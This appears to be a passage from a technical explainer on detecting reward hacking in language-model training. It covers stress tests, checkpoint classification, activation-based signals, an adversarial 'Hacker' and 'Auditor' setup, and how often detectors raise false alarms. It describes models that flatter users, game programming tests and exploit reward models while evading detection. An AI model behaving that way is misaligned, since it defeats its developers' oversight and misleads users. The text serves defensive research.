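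As with GPT-4o, OpenAI has published no ablation. Two training runs, one without the personality reward and one with the reward but without the reused responses, would show how much each contributed. OpenAI also has not explained how it built the reward, so it is unknown whether the preference came from human raters, a judge model or the wording of its instructions. The company says only that the evidence "suggests" the wider habit came from Nerdy training.

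*The goblins are the paperclips*, a commentary from May 2026, argues that people noticed this habit only because it involved a single noun that anyone could search for. A reward that changed how a model frames ambiguous questions, or how often it uses a tool, would leave no such word to count. The commentary's claim that hidden cases are probably much more common is a guess, but even in this case, OpenAI included the word "goblin" in its first check only because a researcher had happened to see it a few times.

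## Measurements that show a reward has stopped tracking its objective

A rising reward doesn't show whether the policy is improving or exploiting a flaw in the reward. When there is no word like "goblin" whose overuse would reveal the problem, developers have to compare the total reward with something else, such as an independent standard, the separate reward terms or simple statistics on the responses.

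### The reward against an independent standard

The most direct check is to score the same responses with both the reward and a better standard at intervals during training. Gao and colleagues used a gold model as the standard. In ordinary training, it might be human ratings, a test that the policy has never trained on, or a judge from another model family. Developers need to run this check on the policy's current responses, because a reward can be accurate on the responses used to audit it but wrong about what the policy now writes.

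Checking a reward against human ratings can take hundreds of comparisons per checkpoint. Suppose raters prefer one checkpoint's responses to the starting model's 60% of the time, and the next checkpoint's 55% of the time. With 200 comparisons per checkpoint, each win rate has a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points, so the fall could easily be due to chance. For a five-point fall to equal two standard errors of the difference, each checkpoint needs almost 800 comparisons.

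AI judges are cheaper than human raters but may share the reward's bias, especially when an AI model also supplied the training labels. Wang and colleagues point out that the reward then inherits the labeling model's blind spots. Human ratings of a sample of current responses can expose such a bias.

### Each reward term against the total

A log of only the total reward doesn't show which term is rising. In Yuan and colleagues' mathematics run, plotting the three terms separately showed that accuracy was falling while the total rose.

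Averages show which rewards the policy is earning, but not which one drives the update. GRPO responds to differences between the responses in a group, so one way to estimate a term's effective weight is to calculate its share of the variation in the total:

$$s_k=\frac{\text{Cov}(w_kR_k,\ R)}{\text{Var}(R)}$$

Here $R$ is the total reward, and the covariance and variance are computed over the responses in one group. The terms' shares add up to 1.

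In the earlier group of eight answers, one was correct but unformatted and two were formatted but wrong. With equal weights, format accounts for two thirds of the variation in total reward and correctness for one third. With a format weight of 0.1, correctness accounts for almost all of it. If none of the eight answers is correct, format accounts for all of it at any weight above zero. A developer can average these shares over many groups to detect when a small coefficient has acquired a large effective weight.

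A developer can't tell from a term's share whether the term measures the right thing. They need an independent standard or a targeted test, such as OpenAI's comparison of answers with and without creature words.

### Length, repetition, diversity and KL divergence

Developers can compute some statistics from the text alone, without a judge or labels. These include average response length, the share of repeated phrases, and the diversity of the wording. One diversity measure, distinct-n, divides the number of different n-word sequences by the total number of n-word sequences. The phrase "very good, very good" contains two different words out of four, so its distinct-1 score is 0.5. KL divergence also takes little compute to estimate from the probabilities that the policy and the starting model give to sampled responses.

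These statistics detect gross failures. Average length alone would have revealed both the nine-token guesses in Li and colleagues' experiments and the solutions padded to more than 140 steps. But the statistics can miss flattery, because a flattering answer can have normal length and varied wording. Measuring repetition within each response would also have missed the goblins, which became tiresome because they recurred across conversations.

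KL divergence measures how far the policy has moved, but a policy can get better or worse while moving the same distance. Gao and colleagues' experiments suggest that a KL threshold that works in one run may stop another too early or too late.

### A worked training log

Suppose a developer trains a model on mathematics with a correctness reward and a learned style reward. At each checkpoint, the model answers the same 10,000 test problems, and raters compare 200 of its answers with the starting model's. The style column shows the style reward multiplied by its weight.

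| Step | Total reward | Correctness | Style | Human win rate | Words per answer | Repeated phrases | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 50% | 310 | 4% | 0 |
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.42 | 58% | 325 | 4% | 4 |
| 200 | 1.09 | 0.49 | 0.60 | 59% | 340 | 4% | 9 |
| 300 | 1.25 | 0.44 | 0.81 | 54% | 365 | 5% | 15 |
| 400 | 1.39 | 0.31 | 1.08 | 43% | 520 | 13% | 22 |

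The first warning appears in the correctness column at step 200. In the first 100 steps, correctness contributed 0.08 of the 0.20 gain in total reward. In the next 100, it contributed 0.01 of 0.19. The model may have reached the limit of its ability, so the slowdown is a reason to investigate rather than proof of a problem. By step 300, correctness has fallen by 0.05, far more than chance would produce on 10,000 problems, and the developer should go back to an earlier checkpoint.

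The human win rate also drops at step 300, but 200 comparisons are too few to rule out chance. It falls clearly only at step 400, when length and repetition also jump. KL divergence rises steadily throughout. A KL limit of 10 would have ended the run near its best point, and a limit of 20 would have allowed most of the damage, but the developer could not have known in advance which to choose.

Correctness was the main evidence here because the developer could measure it on thousands of problems and the policy could not easily fake it. If both reward terms were learned scores, both might keep rising while the answers got worse. The human ratings would then be the main evidence, and more than 200 of them would be worth paying for.

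### Editing responses to test the evaluator

An evaluator that rewards good content should change its score when the content changes, but not when only the presentation changes. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) turns this idea into a method called the Evaluator Stress Test, which makes controlled edits to responses, checks whether the edits are valid, and measures how the score changes.

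Suppose an evaluator gives a medical answer a score of 0.80. Removing the answer's headings and bold type lowers the score to 0.55, although the facts are the same. Keeping the formatting but replacing the correct dose with a dangerous one lowers it only to 0.78. This evaluator is mostly rewarding format, and training a policy on its scores would barely penalize a wrong dose. Tiwari and colleagues similarly reworded solutions to measure how much of a process reward came from wording.

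Akter and colleagues tested the method on 1,200 human-annotated language model cases, covering four tasks, two model sizes, two training methods and two judges. Precision was 74.2% and recall 78.6%, so about one flag in four was false and about one real case in five was missed. Warning signs appeared before quality declined, and using the method to correct training raised the human win rate by 8.3 percentage points.

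Results were slightly better on 2,156 episodes from other kinds of reinforcement learning, such as simulated environments with physics bugs, where precision was 78.4% and recall was 81.7%. Tracking the correlation between proxy and true scores worked in both settings, but each setting needed its own edits. Every edit requires at least one more call to the evaluator, so a developer would probably test only a sample of responses.

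*Judge Reliability Harness* presents an open-source library that automates similar tests for AI judges. It edits responses in ways that either preserve or alter their meaning, then checks whether the judge's scores change when the meaning changes and stay the same when it doesn't.

### Classifying changes between checkpoints

A single average for each checkpoint can hide prompts on which the policy is getting worse. *When RLHF Fails* (Abahana, 2026) compares responses to the same prompt at successive checkpoints and classifies each change by whether the proxy score and a judge's score rose or fell.

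| Proxy score | Judge's score | Classification |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Stable alignment |
| Rises | Falls | Reward hacking |
| Falls | Falls | Optimization collapse |
| Falls | Rises | Proxy under-alignment |

If neither score changes, the method applies the label "conservative stagnation". It uses a separate label, "evaluator gaming", for changes where two judges' scores move in opposite directions. Each checkpoint requires one call to each judge per prompt.

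Abahana applied the scheme to models about the size of GPT-2, using 64 prompts and 1,920 changes. A Claude model and a GPT model rated the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 10. In one case, a model went from recommending H&R Block and TurboTax for preparing taxes to inventing products called "UberTax" and "LyftTax". The proxy score rose from −0.375 to −0.198, while the judges' scores fell from 6 to 2 and from 7 to 4.

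In three of the twelve training setups, the checkpoint averages showed no reward hacking although individual prompts did. Between steps 600 and 1,000 of the PPO run without a KL penalty, 18.8% of the prompts fit the reward hacking pattern, even though the average proxy score fell and the average judge score rose, which is the opposite of that pattern.

Some of those cases are probably noise. The scheme counts any change in score, however small, and each judge rated each response only once. Across the whole run without a KL penalty, 37 of 256 changes (14.45%) counted as reward hacking. Both scores moved in only 120 of the 256. If the two scores had moved up and down at random, about 30 of those 120 would have counted as reward hacking. Penalizing responses on which the reward model was uncertain lowered the rate to about 11%, but there is too little data to rule out chance.

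Abahana also trained a simple model to predict reward hacking before it happened, using the current scores, KL divergence, length, diversity and repetition. Its AUROC was 0.821, which is the probability that it scores a random case where hacking followed above a random case where it didn't (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Precision was only 16.7%. On the 576 test cases, this works out to 180 flags, of which 30 were correct, and 8 missed cases.

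The strongest predictor in this model was a high score from the main judge before the change. A noisy score that happens to be high tends to fall the next time, so the model may partly have been predicting noise. The model was also trained and tested on the same prompts and runs. Abahana recommends using such warnings only to choose which prompts and checkpoints people should review.

How often the judges disagreed also depended on how large a change had to be to count. Their average scores moved in opposite directions in 14 of 31 changes between checkpoints. When Abahana ignored movements of up to 0.1 on the ten-point scale, only one of those 14 disagreements remained.

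### Signals inside the models

A response that exploits the reward model can receive the same score as a good one while producing different activations inside the model. *InfoRM* (2024) makes this difference easier to detect by training the reward model with an information bottleneck, which compresses each response into a representation that keeps what predicts human preferences and drops other details. When overoptimization began, outliers appeared among these representations, and the paper's Cluster Separation Index changed abruptly. The index does not work for reward models without the bottleneck, because outliers in those models were not reliably linked to overoptimization.

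A later paper, *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025), measures how unusual a response is with the Mahalanobis distance:

$$d(z)=\sqrt{(z-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu)}$$

Here $z$ is the response's compressed representation, and $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the representations of the supervised model's responses. If $z$ were a single number with a standard deviation of 0.1, a response 0.5 from the mean would have a distance of 5. In the experiments, hacked responses were outliers, while normal ones stayed close to the supervised model's. A new and better kind of answer might also be an outlier, so outliers still need checking.

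*The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) measures changes in the policy instead of the reward model. Energy loss is the drop in the total magnitude of the activations between a layer's input and its output. Energy loss in the final layer increased after reinforcement learning in every model and dataset tested, and an excessive increase often coincided with reward hacking. Since some increase is normal, a developer has to know how much to expect before treating an increase as a warning.

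*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trains a detector on exploits that another model finds. In the first stage, a policy called the Hacker learns to earn high scores from a fixed reward model while avoiding detection. A small network called the Auditor learns to distinguish the Hacker's exploits from responses that people preferred, using the reward model's activations just before the final score.

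Some of the Hacker's high-scoring responses may be good, so a filter selects which ones to label as exploits. For each prompt, it calculates the direction in the activations from the rejected response to the preferred one. It then selects responses that outscore the preferred response but lie in a different direction.

In the second stage, the researchers train an ordinary policy and multiply its reward by the Auditor's confidence:

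$$R_{\text{gated}}=R\cdot A^{\gamma}$$

where $A$ is the estimated probability that the response is genuine and $\gamma$ sets how harshly to penalize doubt. With $\gamma=1$, a reward of 4 becomes 3.6 when $A$ is 0.9 and 0.4 when $A$ is 0.1. The formula needs positive rewards to work properly, because a suspicious response with a reward of −4 would improve to −0.4. Since the zero point of a learned reward is arbitrary, a developer would have to shift the scores first.

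The results for Llama-3.1-8B were as follows.

| Measure | Before reinforcement learning | PPO | PPO with KL penalty | PPO with Auditor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 34.1% | 67.6% | 53.8% | 36.4% |
| Helpfulness score | 44.8 | 79.2 | 70.1 | 78.6 |
| Rate of gaming programming tests | 3.8% | 56.9% | 43.7% | 18.4% |
| Programming problems solved | 31.6% | 37.1% | 34.8% | 38.4% |

The Auditor removed most of the added sycophancy with almost no loss of helpfulness, while the KL penalty reduced sycophancy less and lowered helpfulness by nine points. Retraining the reward model on the Hacker's responses, without the Auditor, lowered sycophancy only to 43.1%. Reading the activations therefore had a benefit beyond that of new training examples.

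Beigi and colleagues keep the Auditor fixed in the second stage because, they argue, ordinary training applies less pressure than the Hacker did. The policy could still discover an exploit that the Hacker never tried, though this is less likely given that an Auditor trained on one kind of exploit also helped suppress others. The method also needs an extra reinforcement learning run to train the Hacker, and measures of true quality to check the examples of good responses.

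### Inferring the reward from the trained model

Outside researchers rarely have access to a developer's reward model. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) try to reconstruct the reward from responses written before and after training. They rely on the same relation as DPO, in which a response that training has made more likely must have earned a higher reward than other responses to the same prompt.

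The method infers a reward by training a new network to pick out the trained model's response from a set that also contains several responses from the original model. The network assigns each response a score $R_i$ and chooses it with probability $e^{R_i}/\sum_j e^{R_j}$. If the trained model's response scores 2 and three others score 1, 0.5 and 0, the network picks correctly 58% of the time. As the network improves, its scores increasingly reflect whatever distinguishes the trained model's responses, and these scores are used as the inferred reward.

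A second network, called a sparse autoencoder, then breaks each score into contributions from a small number of features. The researchers look for features whose contributions are unusually large on known examples of hacking. The method flags any feature that contributes more than two standard deviations above its normal amount. Suppose a feature normally adds 0.2 to the score, with a standard deviation of 0.1, but adds 0.6 on the hacked examples. It would be flagged because its contribution is four standard deviations above normal.

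The inferred rewards had a correlation of at least 0.89 with the true ones. New policies trained on the inferred rewards won between 48% and 52% of comparisons with the original trained models. The flagged features identified hacked responses with more than 90% precision. Their AUROC was 0.86 to 0.91, compared with 0.58 to 0.79 for a threshold on the proxy score.

These tests covered artificial overoptimization, excessive length and excessive refusals, so the researchers knew what to look for and had examples of it. A developer facing an unknown failure would have to inspect the features without either. Beigi and colleagues also acknowledge that different rewards can produce the same policy. The method also treats every change in behavior as something the reward favored. If general training made DeepSeek's model worse at programming, IR³ could wrongly identify the worse programs as rewarded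 behavior.

Detection requires training both networks, and correcting the policy takes more compute. Three of the four corrections the paper proposes need another round of PPO. The fourth fine-tunes the model on its own high-scoring responses that do not rely on the suspect features.

### How often the detectors are wrong

A detector's precision depends on how common hacking is in the data. If half of the 1,200 cases for the Evaluator Stress Test were real gaming, its published precision and recall would imply that it flagged about 27% of the honest cases. At the same error rates, 13% of its flags would be correct in a training run where 5% of responses game the evaluator. The actual figure depends on the true share of gaming in the test set, but precision will fall whenever hacking is rarer in training than in the test set.

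Detectors also perform differently on different kinds of data. *RH-Detect* (Quan, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) combined eleven public datasets into a benchmark of 92,761 entries. It tested six general-purpose language models, with no special training, as detectors on 5,021 transcripts from six of the datasets. The best, Qwen 3.5 Flash, had an AUROC of 0.962.

The models wrongly flagged between 2.2% (Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite) and 35.3% (GPT-5 Nano) of honest responses. If 100 out of 10,000 responses were hacked, these rates would produce about 220 and 3,500 false alarms. Even at the lower rate, about two thirds of a detector's flags would be wrong if it caught every hack.

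The four strongest detectors were 10.7 to 15.9 percentage points less accurate on two datasets of long tool-use transcripts than on the rest. Quan and colleagues caution that these datasets also differ in their tasks and labeling, so tool use may not be the cause. The transcripts contained no sycophancy, which appeared only in the benchmark's multiple-choice questions. The high AUROC is therefore little evidence that these detectors would have caught GPT-4o's flattery.

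Small changes to a detector's input also affected how well it performed. Removing the reasoning from the transcripts raised the AUROC of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model from 0.779 to 0.849. The same change lowered the AUROC of Qwen 3.5 Flash from 0.977 to 0.950, though that test used a smaller set of transcripts.

Training a detector helped on average, but not on every dataset. Quan and colleagues fine-tuned the smaller Qwen model on five datasets at a time and tested it on the sixth. Its average AUROC rose from 0.859 to 0.895, but on School of Reward Hacks, a dataset of short writing and programming tasks, it fell from 0.869 to 0.729. Training on multiple-choice questions gave an AUROC of 0.999 on other multiple-choice questions but 0.492, no better than chance, on open-ended transcripts. Developers should therefore test a detector on labeled responses from the training run it will monitor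 before relying on it.

### Testing a reward model before training

Benchmarks such as RewardBench are meant to detect flawed reward models before a training run is wasted on them. But Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025) found in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* that scores on existing benchmarks correlate only weakly with the performance of policies trained on the reward models. In Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment, reward models with almost identical accuracy often chose different responses as the best of sixteen, which suggests one reason for the weak correlation.

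Kim and colleagues recommend comparing responses that differ in correctness but are otherwise as similar as possible, so that a reward model cannot succeed by recognizing style. They also recommend many comparisons for each test, across a wide range of good and bad responses from a variety of models. The benchmark then covers more of the responses a policy may produce during training, although it cannot include those that only the future policy will write.

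They also warn against designing a benchmark solely to predict overoptimization. The designs that predicted it most closely were worse at predicting some measures of the trained policy's performance. A reward model that gave every response the same score would be impossible to overoptimize, but a policy could learn nothing from it.
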